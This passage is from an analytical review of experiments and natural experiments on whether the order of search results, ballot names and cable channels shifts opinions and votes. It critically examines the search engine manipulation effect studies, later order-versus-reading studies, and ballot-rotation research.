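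The VMP has a sensible meaning in a two-candidate race that starts level, where it equals the favoured candidate's winning margin among the people who searched. Each person who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so a shift of 18.6 points opens a gap of about 37. This interpretation fails with three candidates. Zweig constructs an example in which each of three candidates rises from 200 votes to 420 in a group of 600, which gives a VMP of 110%.

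### Voters in a real election

The Indian experiment comes closest to the situation people worry about, and it produced by far the smallest effect. Each candidate gained support in the group whose ranking favoured him: Gandhi 4.1 points, Kejriwal 2.3 and Modi 4.2. The experiment had no neutral group, so these gains could include changes that would have happened under any ranking.

The other two groups offer a partial substitute. Modi, for example, gained 32 votes among the 753 people who saw him favoured and lost 34 among the 1,397 who saw a rival favoured. As shares of each group, those changes differ by 6.7 percentage points for Modi and 4.7 for each of the other candidates. This comparison is between a helpful ranking and a harmful one, so it overstates the advantage over a neutral ranking. The same comparison in the US online experiment gives 37 points.

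Familiarity with the candidates may explain the gap, but the evidence is mixed. The Indian participants rated their familiarity at around 8 out of 10, and a national campaign was under way. In the US online experiment, the VMP was 19.3% among people who said they knew the candidates well and 38.7% among those who did not. Within the Indian sample, however, familiarity made no significant difference. The Indian participants also searched for less than half as long as the people in San Diego and had three candidates to choose from, which could also have contributed to the gap.

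Epstein and Robertson also give much higher figures for India, 19.8% and 24.5%, which they calculated by removing participants after seeing their responses. Across the whole sample, 56 people chose the favoured candidate before the search and someone else after it. The researchers called these responses "oppositional" and recalculated without them. This lowered the number of people choosing the favoured candidate before the search from 728 to 672 but left the number after it at 805, which gives the 19.8%. The 24.5% comes from doing the same for the 891 people who took part after a local consultant had helped to improve the rankings. That group's VMP was 12.3% before anyone was removed.

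This procedure would produce a positive result even if rankings had no effect. Suppose 500 out of 1,000 people choose the favoured candidate before a search. By chance, 50 of them then switch away and 50 other people switch to the candidate, so the total is still 500. Deleting the 50 who switched away makes it look as if support rose from 450 to 500, a VMP of 11%.

Epstein and Robertson justify this by arguing that a search company could identify voters likely to react against a ranking and avoid showing it to them. That may be possible, but they did not test it. They identified these people only by their final answers, which a company would not have in advance, and some may simply have changed their minds after reading. The best estimate from this experiment remains 10.6%, or 3.6 points.

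The 80% figure is the VMP among moderate Republicans in the US online experiment, with a 95% confidence interval of 62.5% to 97.5%. They were one of many overlapping groups that the researchers examined and called "somewhat arbitrary". Zweig, who mistakenly places this result in India, points out that anyone who checks enough small groups will find an extreme one by chance. The lowest VMP on the same list was 15%, among people who supported an uncommon party.

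### Who notices a biased ranking

In the first San Diego experiment, which had the entirely one-sided first page, a quarter of the people in the biased groups showed some awareness of the bias. To hide the bias, Epstein and Robertson swapped the fourth result with the twenty-seventh, which put one page for the rival among the first six. In the next version they swapped the third with the twenty-eighth, and nobody showed awareness. The same swap worked less well online, where 8.6% showed awareness. In India the figure was 0.5%, the source of the often repeated claim that 99.5% of participants had no idea the rankings were biased.

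That claim goes further than the evidence. Epstein and Robertson asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" people, because asking directly about bias would have prompted people to report it. They counted someone as aware of the bias if the person ticked yes and then typed a term such as "biased" or "skewed". Someone who noticed the bias but didn't mind it would therefore count as unaware, as would someone who disliked it but left the comment box empty. They acknowledge that they probably missed some people who were aware.

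A later experiment suggests that they missed many. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) put a banner above the results that told participants which candidate the ranking favoured. Under the same scoring method, only 21.5% of participants counted as aware of the bias. It's unlikely that nearly four in five ignored the banner, though some may have. The 99.5% is better read as the share of people who did not complain about bias.

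Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people. In the US online experiment, the VMP was 45.0% among the 120 participants who showed awareness of the bias and 36.3% among the other 1,280. This difference could easily be chance because the aware group was so small. But the 2017 study found a larger difference among participants who received no warning, with a VMP of 67.9% for those who noticed the bias and 36.8% for those who did not. The researchers suggest that people trust search engines so much that they take a one-sided page as a sign that the candidate ranked higher is better.

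Other explanations are possible, because participants were not randomly assigned to notice the bias. Those who noticed it may have read more carefully and so taken in more of the one-sided material. The evidence still counts against the idea that people discount a ranking as soon as they see it is slanted.

### Warnings and alternating results

The warning banner was part of an experiment on ways to weaken the effect. The researchers collected data from 3,600 people, most of them American, in the ten days before the British election of May 2015. They chose the 15 web pages that most strongly favoured David Cameron and the 15 that most strongly favoured Ed Miliband, and again changed only their order. One third of the participants saw no warning, one third saw the banner, and one third saw the banner plus a label beside every result showing which candidate it favoured.

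| Warning | Net gain for favoured candidate, out of 800 people | VMP | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 39.0% | 19.1 |
| Banner | 88 | 22.1% | 11.0 |
| Banner and labels | 52 | 13.8% | 6.5 |

Without a warning, the shift was almost the same as in the earlier US online experiment, although the election and the pages were new. The labels cut the shift by about two thirds. With them, participants could see that the results switched to the other candidate at the sixteenth place, and they opened and read noticeably more of the pages from there on. Some may also have reacted against the ranking, since the number who abandoned the favoured candidate rose from 29 without a warning to 50 with the labels.

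These warnings would be hard to reproduce outside an experiment. The researchers knew which candidate each page favoured because they had paid people to rate every page. A real search engine would have to judge millions of pages, on questions that often have more than two sides. A company that wanted to steer voters would also have no reason to add the warnings. Epstein and colleagues therefore proposed a browser extension that would detect bias independently of the search company. Nobody has shown that such a tool would be accurate enough, or that people would still heed its warnings after months of use.

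The study's other proposal was to alternate results for the two candidates, as an equal-time rule would require. The researchers report that only this eliminated the effect completely. That is close to true by definition, since a page that favours neither candidate has no favoured candidate to gain votes. Of the 400 people who saw the alternating results without a warning, 91 (23%) still changed their vote, compared with 26% in the biased groups. The changes mostly cancelled out, leaving Miliband with a net gain of 13 votes.

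Alternation therefore makes a search page's influence more even but not smaller. It also requires someone to decide which sides deserve equal space. For most searches it would defeat the purpose, because people use a search engine to find the best pages first.

In his testimony, Epstein mentions another way to weaken the effect, from an experiment on why people trust high-ranking results. Participants first searched for simple facts on a version of the search engine that put the correct answers at random positions in the list. Biased political rankings then influenced them less, though he gives no figures for the reduction. This somewhat supports the idea that people learn from everyday searches to trust the top result.

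### Other subjects, repeated searches and videos

Elections are unusual because people have to pick a side. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same design for three other questions, with data from March 2016. They accepted only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the subject, and they did not mask the bias.

| Question | People in biased groups | Choosing the favoured view | Increase | Shift in percentage points | Noticed bias |
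|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is artificial intelligence useful or dangerous? | 246 | 124 → 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 | 38.2% |
| Is fracking helpful or dangerous? | 286 | 136 → 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 | 50.3% |
| Are people born gay or do they choose to be? | 252 | 135 → 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 | 28.6% |

These shifts are smaller than those for the unknown Australian politicians but much larger than the Indian result. The smallest was on sexual orientation, where participants said they already knew the arguments fairly well (7.3 out of 10, compared with 3 to 4 for the other subjects). The results show that the effect isn't limited to candidates, but three subjects are too few to show that rankings affect opinions about "anything at all".

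The fracking results also show the influence of the pages themselves. On an 11-point scale, people who saw an alternating list moved 0.73 points against fracking. Those whose ranking favoured fracking moved 0.70 points towards it, and those whose ranking opposed it moved 1.76 points against it. A ranking therefore adds to the overall effect of the pages, and it can push opinion further in the direction they already lean.

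*The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (Epstein, Newland and Tang, 2025) reports a more demanding test, which used Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton as the candidates and collected data over two days in May 2016. The participants were Americans who knew both candidates well but had not decided how to vote. After one search the VMP was 11.5%, or roughly 6 percentage points if about half of them chose the favoured candidate beforehand. This is much closer to the Indian result than to the Australian ones, which suggests that familiarity with the candidates limits the effect even among people who call themselves undecided.

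That study mainly tested whether repetition strengthens the effect. A separate group searched three times with the same bias, and its VMP rose from 14.3% after the first search to 20.2% after the second and 22.6% after the third. Each search added less than the one before. The later searches also included new pages, so they gave people more to read as well as another biased ranking. All three searches took place in one session, so the study did not measure what happens over the weeks of a campaign.

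Reordering videos produced the largest shifts. Epstein and Flores (2024), in *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, built a copy of YouTube with 40 videos about the 2019 Australian election and changed only their order. American participants, tested in December 2021 and January 2022, watched for 10 to 15 minutes. The VMP was 51.5% in an experiment with 959 people. In another with 491 people, the researchers masked the bias by putting two videos for the rival candidate in second and third place. The share of participants who showed awareness of the bias fell from 33.0% to 14.6%, and the VMP was higher, at 65.6%. With the candidates starting about level, the two VMPs correspond to shifts of roughly 26 and 33 percentage points.

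Order affects what people see more on a video site than on a search page. In this experiment, the next video in the list started automatically when one ended, and participants could not turn this off. More than half of the videos they watched were ones the site had lined up. In 15 minutes they could probably see only a few of the 40. The experiment changed only the order and kept every video available, but in practice this came close to choosing the videos for them. It also tested autoplay as much as the ranking.

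Participants' ratings suggest that a favourable ranking often works by lowering opinion of the rival. In the unmasked video experiment, the overall impression of the favoured candidate rose by 0.35 on a 10-point scale, while the impression of the other candidate fell by 2.19. After one search about Trump and Clinton, the favoured candidate's rating hardly changed and the rival's fell by 0.90. In the British experiment, people who saw the alternating results lowered their ratings of both Cameron and Miliband by about 1.1 points, presumably because real coverage of politicians is harsher than the polite biographies they had just read. The asymmetry may therefore arise because a biased ranking determines which candidate gets most of the criticism. On the three non-election subjects, however, ratings of the favoured view rose about as much as ratings of the other view fell.

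### Replication and limits

Most of this evidence comes from one group. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025) is the thirteenth study in the series that Epstein and Robertson began. The group has reproduced its own result. In one condition of *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, a 2022 study of answer boxes, 208 people saw an ordinary biased ranking without a box, and the VMP was 44.1%. Repeating a method within one group helps rule out chance, but it cannot reveal problems in the method itself, such as the choice of pages or the wording of the instructions.

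The group also says that others have replicated the effect many times, but this is overstated. Epstein and Li cite 15 works as full or partial replications, and Epstein wrote or co-wrote eight of them. One of those eight is about whether having to click on something makes people less willing to disclose personal information. The independent works include an audit of how Google selects news and a study of biased rating sites. Judging by their titles, neither was designed to repeat the experiment. Others are more relevant, such as a 2017 experiment by Frances Pogacar and colleagues on how search results influence decisions about medical treatments. The list also includes the zoo experiment by Draws and colleagues, which is mainly relevant to whether the order itself or the reading that follows from it causes the shift.

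The search data in the 2024 and 2025 papers date from the spring of 2016, so the evidence is older than the publication dates suggest. Epstein and Li argue that search engines have changed little since then, apart from additions such as answer boxes, but they call for new tests with current participants.

The researchers looked for people who were undecided, had no strong beliefs or had never heard of the candidates, and who were therefore the easiest for a ranking to influence. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an effect exists, and undecided voters matter in close elections. But people who are undecided about a foreign election have no party loyalty, no friends discussing it and no reason to care who wins, so they differ a great deal from undecided voters in their own country. The drop from about 19 points to between 4 and 6 gives some idea of how much that difference matters.

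The researchers also asked participants to search, did not let them write their own query, and told them to clarify their views so that they could decide who deserved their vote. Outside an experiment, many undecided voters would never run such a search, and those who did might look for something narrower, such as a candidate's tax policy. Asking people to research a choice and then choose again probably encourages some of them to change their answer. That cannot explain why participants moved toward the candidate the ranking favored, but it may have made the shift larger.

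The researchers disagree about whether their figures are too high or too low. In 2017, Epstein and colleagues called their results an upper bound on the influence of ranking bias, because they had used the most one-sided pages available and people without strong opinions. In later papers, the researchers argue that single searches underestimate the real effect, since a company could show people biased results hundreds of times. Unlike the first argument, which is based on how the experiments were run, this one depends on the effects lasting and adding up. None of these studies followed up with participants after a day or a week, and Epstein and Robertson acknowledged that the change might last only hours.

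## Search experiments that separate order from reading

Epstein and Robertson's participants spent most of their time on a first page of search results that favoured one candidate. They saw that candidate's pages first and also read more of them, so either the order or the reading could have changed their votes. To separate the two, an experiment has to vary the order while holding the reading constant, or at least record what people read. Draws and colleagues came closest to this in a 2021 study. They mainly reported that order made no difference, but that result depends on how they measured change.

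### Ten results, five on each side

Draws and colleagues preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They recruited participants with mild views or none through Prolific, an online service for paid research. Of the ten results on each question, three opposed the claim, two somewhat opposed it, two somewhat supported it and three supported it. Only their order differed between participants, and all ten appeared on a single page, so no result could be hidden on a later one.

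The rankings had three degrees of bias. The least biased version mixed the two sides throughout. The moderate version gave one side the first two places and mixed the rest, and the extreme version put one side entirely above the other. Half of the rankings favoured the supporting side and half the opposing side. Participants rated their agreement with the claim on a seven-point scale before and after searching.

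Searching shifted the opinions of about 70% of participants by at least one point, and the average change was 1.06 points. But the size of the change hardly depended on the ranking. Differences at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the ranking had no effect (p = 0.19). In a Bayesian analysis, the data were 8.56 times as likely if the ranking made no difference than if it did. The researchers concluded that order effects are not a likely explanation for the search engine manipulation effect.

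### The missing direction

Both figures measure absolute attitude change, or how far people moved regardless of direction. Suppose that on a well-mixed page, half the readers move up one point and half move down one point. A powerful ranking might instead move three quarters up one point and one quarter down one point. The average absolute change is one point in both cases, so the main test would detect no effect, even though the ranking shifted average opinion by half a point.

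Draws and colleagues had preregistered a plan to use the raw change, which keeps the direction. They switched because half of the pages favoured each side, and opposite shifts would have cancelled out in a combined average. It would have been better to count moves towards the favoured side as positive and moves away from it as negative, much as Epstein and Robertson counted votes for whichever candidate the ranking favoured.

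They later compared the two directions in an unplanned, exploratory analysis. The table shows how the ranking affected what people opened and how their opinions changed.

| Ranking bias | Supporting share of pages opened, supporting side first | Supporting share of pages opened, opposing side first | Attitude change, supporting side first | Attitude change, opposing side first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
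| Little | 53% | 49% | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Moderate | 66% | 44% | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| Extreme | 74% | 32% | +0.50 | −0.17 |

The gap in attitude change between the two directions grows from 0.02 points to 0.17 and then to 0.67. The researchers tested only the 0.67 gap (p = 0.01). This suggests that the ranking did influence opinion and that the main test did not detect it.

The evidence is fairly weak. The published averages imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.16 to 1.18 points for the gap on the extreme page, so the true effect could be slight or substantial. The p-value would also have been above the 0.006 threshold that the researchers set for their planned tests to account for nine hypotheses. And that gap is not clearly larger than the one on the least biased page, since a rough calculation gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the difference.

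Participants were also spread unevenly across topics, because people could only receive a question on which their view was mild. Of the 364 participants, 209 considered whether obesity is a disease and only nine considered zoos. The results may therefore apply more to one partly medical question than to debated topics in general.

### From what people opened to what they thought

Participants opened an average of 2.34 pages. Among the 344 who opened at least one, those who opened a larger share of supporting pages moved further towards support (a correlation of 0.34), which is what an exposure effect would produce.

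The published figures also allow a rough check of whether reading could account for the whole shift. They imply that someone who opened only supporting pages moved about 1.3 points further towards support than someone who opened only opposing pages. On the extreme page, the order changed the supporting share of reading by 42 percentage points. If the reading caused the change in attitude, the gap should be 0.42 × 1.3, or about 0.55 points, and the observed gap was 0.67. For the moderate page, the predicted gap is 0.29 points and the observed gap was 0.17. Both differences between prediction and observation are well within sampling error, so the data can be explained without assuming that people give extra weight to whatever comes first.

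But the calculation assumes that reading changed opinions, which the experiment did not establish. Draws and colleagues assigned the rankings at random but let participants choose which pages to open. Someone might have warmed to a claim while skimming the headlines and opened more supporting pages as a result. The researchers found no link between people's initial views and the side they opened, so a simple preference for agreeable pages is an unlikely explanation. They could not rule out that people changed their minds during the search, because they measured attitudes only at the start and end and did not record the order of the clicks.

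The 77 people who opened equal numbers of pages from each side provide a more direct test of order effects. If people gave extra weight to high-ranked pages, these participants should have moved towards the side at the top, but they did not (p = 0.85).

This result is less informative than it looks. With 77 people, the uncertainty is around 0.6 points in either direction, almost as much as the gap on the extreme page. The group also included people who saw the least biased ranking, where the order had little bias to influence them. Those who read both sides equally under a lopsided ranking may be unusually careful readers, whom order would affect less. A conclusive experiment would have everyone read the same pages in a randomized order, as Qiao and Lagnado's mock trial did with evidence about a crime.

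### Whether a high rank makes a result more believable

*Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes three experiments that used searches about Covid-19 to test whether people trust a result more when it ranks higher. The researchers randomized the rank of each result and asked participants to click the one they would use to answer the question. Participants then rated the trustworthiness of one to three results that the researchers had picked semi-randomly from the page.

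People clicked high-ranked results more often, as usual, but rank was unrelated to how trustworthy they found a result. The researchers chose which results people rated, so this finding doesn't depend on which results people chose to open. It suggests that people use the ranking to decide where to look, but judge the results on other grounds. However, the experiments measured trust in individual results, and a page can influence someone's opinion without seeming especially trustworthy.

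### Health searches

Questions about medical treatments let researchers measure influence by whether people answer correctly. In *The Impact of Search Engine Selection and Sorting Criteria on Vaccination Beliefs*, Allam, Schulz and Nakamoto (2014) altered Google's results on vaccination. In a pilot with 39 American students, one group searched only reputable health sites, another searched only sites that discouraged vaccination, and a third used ordinary Google. A larger online experiment varied the ratio of opposing to supporting pages in five steps, from 0:10 to 10:0. Participants who were offered more anti-vaccination pages knew less about vaccination afterwards, feared side effects more and acknowledged the benefits less.

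This is evidence about selection, although the paper's title uses the word "sorting". The researchers changed which pages people could find, and the anti-vaccination pages differed in quality as well as viewpoint, being the lower-quality set. The results show that a one-sided supply of information affects beliefs, but not what would happen if everyone had the same pages in a different order.

In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions* (2017), Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues varied the proportion of correct results separately from their rank. Sixty participants judged whether each of ten treatments helped, did not help or had inconclusive evidence. Some pages showed eight correct results and two wrong ones, and others showed the reverse. The first correct result appeared in either first or third place.

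The mix of correct and wrong results had a large effect. Participants were right 43% of the time without any search results, 65% of the time with mostly correct results and 23% of the time with mostly wrong ones. Rank had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. On the mostly correct pages, accuracy was 70% when a correct result came first and 59% when the two wrong results came first. The comparison is somewhat biased against rank, because the researchers changed the mix drastically but changed the order only near the top. A drop of 11 percentage points would matter a great deal if it were real.

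*Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions* (Abualsaud and Smucker, 2019) re-examines the click records from this experiment. On results pages that were mostly correct, moving the first correct result from first to third place cut the time people spent reading correct pages from 87 seconds to 67 and raised the time they spent on wrong pages from 17 seconds to 38.

The records also show that clicks don't capture everything people saw. In 53 cases, people answered after seeing only the list of results, without opening any of them. They were right 45% of the time when the list was mostly correct and 14% of the time when it was mostly wrong. The sample is small, and people who don't click may differ from those who do, but the titles and summaries in the list probably influenced their answers.

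One pattern in the health data looks like a genuine order effect favouring the last page read. When people opened one correct page and one wrong one, they answered correctly 56% of the time if the correct page came last and 28% of the time if it came first. If this is a real recency effect, it would often work against the top of a ranking.

Prior beliefs may be a simpler explanation for the pattern. People decide for themselves when to stop, and someone who already believes that cinnamon helps with diabetes may keep reading until a page agrees. The last page would then match their answer because they were looking for agreement. Abualsaud and Smucker acknowledge that they could not check this, since the original experiment did not ask about prior beliefs. Only 84 decisions followed exactly two opened pages, including those where both pages agreed.

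### People who already have an opinion

If rankings influence opinions by changing what people read, they could fail in two ways. People might ignore the order and find pages that suit their views, or they might read the top-ranked pages and remain unconvinced. Experiments with opinionated participants have found both.

*Navigating the Thin Line* (Cau and Tintarev, 2024) reports a preregistered test with 257 people who held strong views on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. Everyone with the same topic had access to the same 40 results. Only the order differed, leaning either slightly or strongly against the participant's own view. When it leaned strongly, people opened a less varied set of pages (p < 0.001), and more of their clicks went to pages they disagreed with. The order therefore affected what people read despite their strong views. The analysis covered clicks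 and search behaviour, so it does not show whether anyone's opinion changed.

In that study, 19% of participants opened none of the search results, and about two thirds of them had seen the strongly biased ranking. Cau and Tintarev suggest a backfire effect, in which a page full of opposing views drives people away. But participants could finish after one minute and received a fixed payment, so some may have just wanted to finish quickly.

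Rieger, Kulane and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Web Search on Debated Topics*, measured both clicks and attitudes. In January 2023, they asked 255 people to prepare for a mock debate by looking for arguments about abortion or about whether obesity is a disease. A balanced page alternated between the two sides. Biased pages began with six results for one side, followed by two neutral ones and two for the other side, so they differed from the balanced page in mix as well as order. Of the pages people opened, 72% confirmed their view when their own side came first, 60% when the results were balanced, and 28% when the other side came first.

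That 44-point difference in reading is as large as the one on the extreme page in the 2021 study. But attitudes did not follow the ranking. Of the people who saw mostly opposing results, 4% switched sides, compared with 12% of those who saw mostly agreeable ones. People who opened more confirming pages tended to hold on to their views better (a correlation of 0.30), but this does not show that the pages were the reason.

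If rankings changed clicks and clicks then changed attitudes, with nothing else linking them, the correlation between ranking and attitude change should equal the product of the correlations for each step. Those were 0.49 between ranking and clicks and 0.30 between clicks and attitude change, which gives about 0.15. The actual correlation among 176 people was −0.06, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, people determined to keep their opinion opened pages that agreed with it. The same determination might explain part of the 0.34 correlation among people with mild views, although their opinions did move with the ranking.

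How much people know about a subject seems to matter less than how firmly they hold their opinion. In *How Is Attitude Change in Web Search Influenced by Users' Informedness?*, a preregistered master's thesis on the same two questions, Kulane (2023) found that well-informed participants were no less likely to change their attitude than uninformed ones. In the study by Rieger and colleagues, people with strong attitudes moved by an average of 0.08 points, compared with 0.79 for those with weak ones. Strongly held beliefs were also difficult to move in the medical searches in *Belief Dynamics in Web Search*, although changing the order and availability of answers shifted some beliefs.

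### Repeated searches and self-chosen queries

A single search may be too short to change a firm opinion. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search*, Wang and Liu (2024) had 1,321 participants carry out three searches in a row on one of four topics, including zoos and school uniforms, on which they already leaned one way. The researchers varied how many of the three result pages were biased and when the biased pages appeared, and found no significant differences in attitude change between the main conditions.

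This is the largest of these experiments, but it is a weaker test than its size suggests. The biased conditions combined results pages that only reordered the results with pages whose first six results all took one side. Some of the results pages meant to counter bias also obscured results. Participants had to open at least three results per search, which reduces the effect of rank. In the first search, they spent an average of only 11 to 15 seconds on each page they opened, which is hardly enough time to read an argument.

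People's views became 0.81 points more moderate on average, and 0.76 points of that change came after the first search. Some of it probably had little to do with the search, because many participants started near the end of the scale, where an inconsistent second answer can only look like moderation. Wang and Liu also report that the timing of biased pages affected people who described themselves as less open to opposing views. That finding comes from groups of 19 to 46 people, after the researchers had divided the sample in three different ways, so it needs a new test.

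When the first search put a participant's own side on top, 67% of people opened pages from both sides. When the same results appeared with the other side on top, 91% did, and people opened an average of 5.3 pages instead of 3.8. Many seem to have read the opposing pages at the top and then continued down the list to find ones they agreed with. A ranking that favours someone's existing view may therefore narrow their reading more than one that favours the opposing view.

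People have even more control when they can write their own queries. *Adapting the Selective Exposure Perspective to Algorithmically Governed Platforms* (Slechten, Courtois and colleagues, 2022) followed participants from their first query to the end of their search in a modified version of Google. The ranking affected what they selected, but they still tailored their reading to maintain their prior beliefs. *Users choose to engage with more partisan news than they are exposed* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2023) found a related pattern in actual use of Google Search, where people engaged with more partisan news than the results pages showed them.

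Search engines can still affect people's beliefs when people choose their own queries. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) report 21 studies, 14 preregistered, on what happens when people's beliefs influence their search terms. Someone who suspects that a food is harmful may search for its dangers and get results about little else. The engine answers the query accurately, but the narrow results limit how far the person's beliefs change. This effect also comes from what people read, which here depends partly on their own search terms.

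### What "order alone" means

"Order alone" can mean that a search company changes only the order of results, or that the order affects readers' opinions without changing what they read. A company that only rearranges ten results can still change which two or three its readers open, and the evidence that rankings influence undecided people mostly concerns this indirect effect. No study has clearly shown that ranking changes the opinions of people who read the same pages, but the studies are too small to rule out a modest effect.

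To be fair to readers who open only two or three results, a ranking has to balance the two sides among the first few results. Draws and colleagues suggest that balancing the first results page as a whole might remove part of the problem, and that shorter stretches at the top would not necessarily need the same balance. Their results count against the second suggestion. Every results page in their experiment was balanced as a whole, but the extreme version still changed the supporting share of what people read by 42 percentage points. Mixing the two sides from the top down reduced the difference to four points.

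## Ballots and television channels: positions set by lot or accident

Participants in search experiments know they are in a study, and nothing depends on their answers. Elections, television line-ups and email lists provide evidence about choices people make in ordinary life. In most real lists, as with raw click shares, the effect of position is mixed up with the effect of quality. But in a few, a lottery, a rotation rule or a historical accident set the order more or less at random, so researchers can treat them as natural experiments.

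### Rotated ballots in Ohio

Ohio rotates the names on its ballots. In 1992, each precinct used the previous precinct's order with the first name moved to the end, so every candidate came first in some precincts and last in others. *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (Miller and Krosnick, 1998) compared precinct results for 118 races in the state's three largest counties.

Name order made a statistically significant difference in 57 of the races (48%), nearly always in favour of names near the top. In those races, candidates received on average 2.33 percentage points more of the vote when listed first than when listed last. This average overstates the typical effect because it leaves out races where the difference was too small to detect. In two-candidate races, for example, the gains from being listed first averaged 2.74 points where they were significant and 1.14 points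 where they were not.

The effect was smaller when voters had more information. For George Bush and Bill Clinton, the major-party presidential candidates, the gap between first and last place was under half a point in every county and never statistically significant. Across all the races, the gap was 1.3 points smaller when the ballot showed the candidates' parties, and 1.6 points smaller in the race with the most newspaper coverage than in the race with the least, other things being equal. Miller and Krosnick calculated that four of the 118 races could have had a different winner if every precinct had used the same order.

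Rotation only approximates random assignment, because a pattern in the list of precincts could put one candidate first in areas that already favor them. Miller and Krosnick found little sign of this. They compared turnout, registration and the number of votes cast across groups of precincts with different name orders, and only two of 159 comparisons were significant, fewer than chance alone would usually produce.

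### California's alphabet lottery

California adds a lottery to the rotation. Officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random to set the order of names in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts. The names then rotate through the other 79. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this system to study 80 statewide races between 1978 and 2002.

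Ho and Imai began with an earlier finding that George W. Bush's share of the 2000 presidential vote in California was more than nine points higher where he was listed first on the ballot than where he was listed last. MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects* gives the figure as almost 10 points. With seven candidates, each came first in only 11 or 12 districts, and the districts that listed Bush first happened to have more registered Republicans. Ballot order can't have caused that, because people registered before the election. When Ho and Imai compared first place with all the other positions, Bush's gain fell to about one point and was not statistically significant.

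The lottery had worked properly, but it had run only once for that election, and a single draw can easily favour one candidate's strongest districts. Ho and Imai dealt with this by averaging over many candidates and elections, so that lucky and unlucky draws would tend to cancel out. The table shows the average gain from first place compared with all other positions, in percentage points.

| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
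|---|---|---|
| Democratic | +0.05 | +1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | +2.16 |
| Minor parties | +0.16 to +0.56 | +0.40 to +6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | +1.95 | +3.44 |

(In party primaries, the figures are shares of the party's own vote.)

Order therefore had no detectable effect on the main parties in general elections, but the uncertainty is about one point in either direction, so the results do not rule out an effect large enough to decide a very close race. Minor-party candidates gained only a fraction of a point, though this could be a large part of their vote when they started with well under 1%.

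The larger gains in primaries fit the Ohio results. Voters who know nothing about the candidates can still choose by party in a general election, but not in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party. Ho and Imai estimate that the advantage of first place might have exceeded the winning margin in seven of 59 primaries. In *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, Koppell and Steen (2004) found that candidates in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary did best when listed first in 71 of 79 contests, and that the advantage exceeded the winning margin in seven.

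*Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, 2021) also reports an advantage for the first name, using data from general elections as well as primaries. Miller and Krosnick worked on both this study and the Ohio research, so the two are not fully independent.

### From votes to winners

A gain of two points can change who wins only when a race is close. To find out how often this happens, Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, studied 7,846 Californian elections for city councils and for school and college boards between 1995 and 2008. These races used the same lottery but did not rotate the names, so the same candidate came first on every ballot in a race.

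If order made no difference, first-listed candidates should have won 50.3% of the time, a figure this high because many of the races filled two or three seats. They won 55.1% of the time. Being listed first therefore raised the chance of winning by 4.8 points. It raised the share of the vote by less, an average of about 2.3 points in races with at least three candidates. As Meredith and Salant put it, the top position wins a candidate about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise lose.

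The gain in votes was larger in crowded races, averaging 1.5 points with three or four candidates and 3.4 points with five to nine. But it may not all have come from voters' reactions to the list. Gulzar, Robinson and Ruiz, who studied elections in Colombia, note that campaigns may also respond to ballot position. A candidate who is drawn first might campaign harder or attract more support from the party. This is harder when names rotate from district to district and the lottery takes place late, as in California's statewide races. It is more plausible in the local races, where one candidate is listed first everywhere.

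### A changed vote without a changed opinion

Changing the order of names on a ballot changes almost nothing else. Every name is still available, usually on the same page, and voters can see the candidates at the bottom without opening anything. Unlike the order of search results, ballot order acts at the moment of choice, so it can change a vote without changing an attitude. Someone who has never heard of either candidate for county judge may tick the first name because it is first, and leave the polling station with no opinion of either.

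Very few voters need to behave this way to produce the observed effects. If a small share of voters always choose the first name and everyone else ignores the order, the candidate listed first gains exactly that share of the vote. A gain of 2.3 points therefore requires only about one voter in 43.

This explanation is too simple for the crowded local races. It predicts the same gain for strong and weak candidates, which is roughly what Meredith and Salant found in races with three or four candidates. But in races with five to nine, the gain was 4.4 points for candidates near the top of the range of vote shares and 2.5 for those near the bottom. At least some voters seem to have considered whether the first candidate was any good.

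Voters might have read down the list and stopped at the first acceptable name, a habit that the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Meredith and Salant tested this with races in which people could vote for two or three candidates. A satisficing voter in such a race always has a vote left when they reach the second name, so the first two candidates should do equally well. Instead, the first won 6.9 percentage points more often than the second. Some voters may not have realised they had more than one vote, but a model that allowed for this did not reproduce the pattern either.

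Voters may also treat a high position as a recommendation. Daeubler and Rudolph (2018) include this among the competing explanations for ballot effects, along with satisficing and cognitive bias. Voters in California could make this mistake even though a lottery decides the order there. Election returns cannot show which explanation is right, because they record only how people voted. Of the four routes from rank to opinion, an order effect is the closest match, although the evidence for it here concerns votes rather than attitudes.

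### Fox News's place in the cable line-up

Television channels provide better evidence that position can change political preferences. *Bias in Cable News* (Martin and Yurukoglu, 2017) used the fact that Fox News, a conservative American channel, has different numbers on different local cable systems. Many systems were adding new channels when Fox News launched in 1996, and they often gave each one the next free number. Its position therefore depended partly on when a system upgraded its equipment and finished its negotiations. Operators then mostly kept the same numbers to avoid confusing customers.

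The most popular channels tend to have low numbers, so a viewer who finishes a programme on one of them and starts flipping through the line-up will reach channel 25 before channel 65, and may stop there. In data from 2005 to 2008, each position closer to the start of the line-up added about 0.17 minutes a week to the average household's viewing of Fox.

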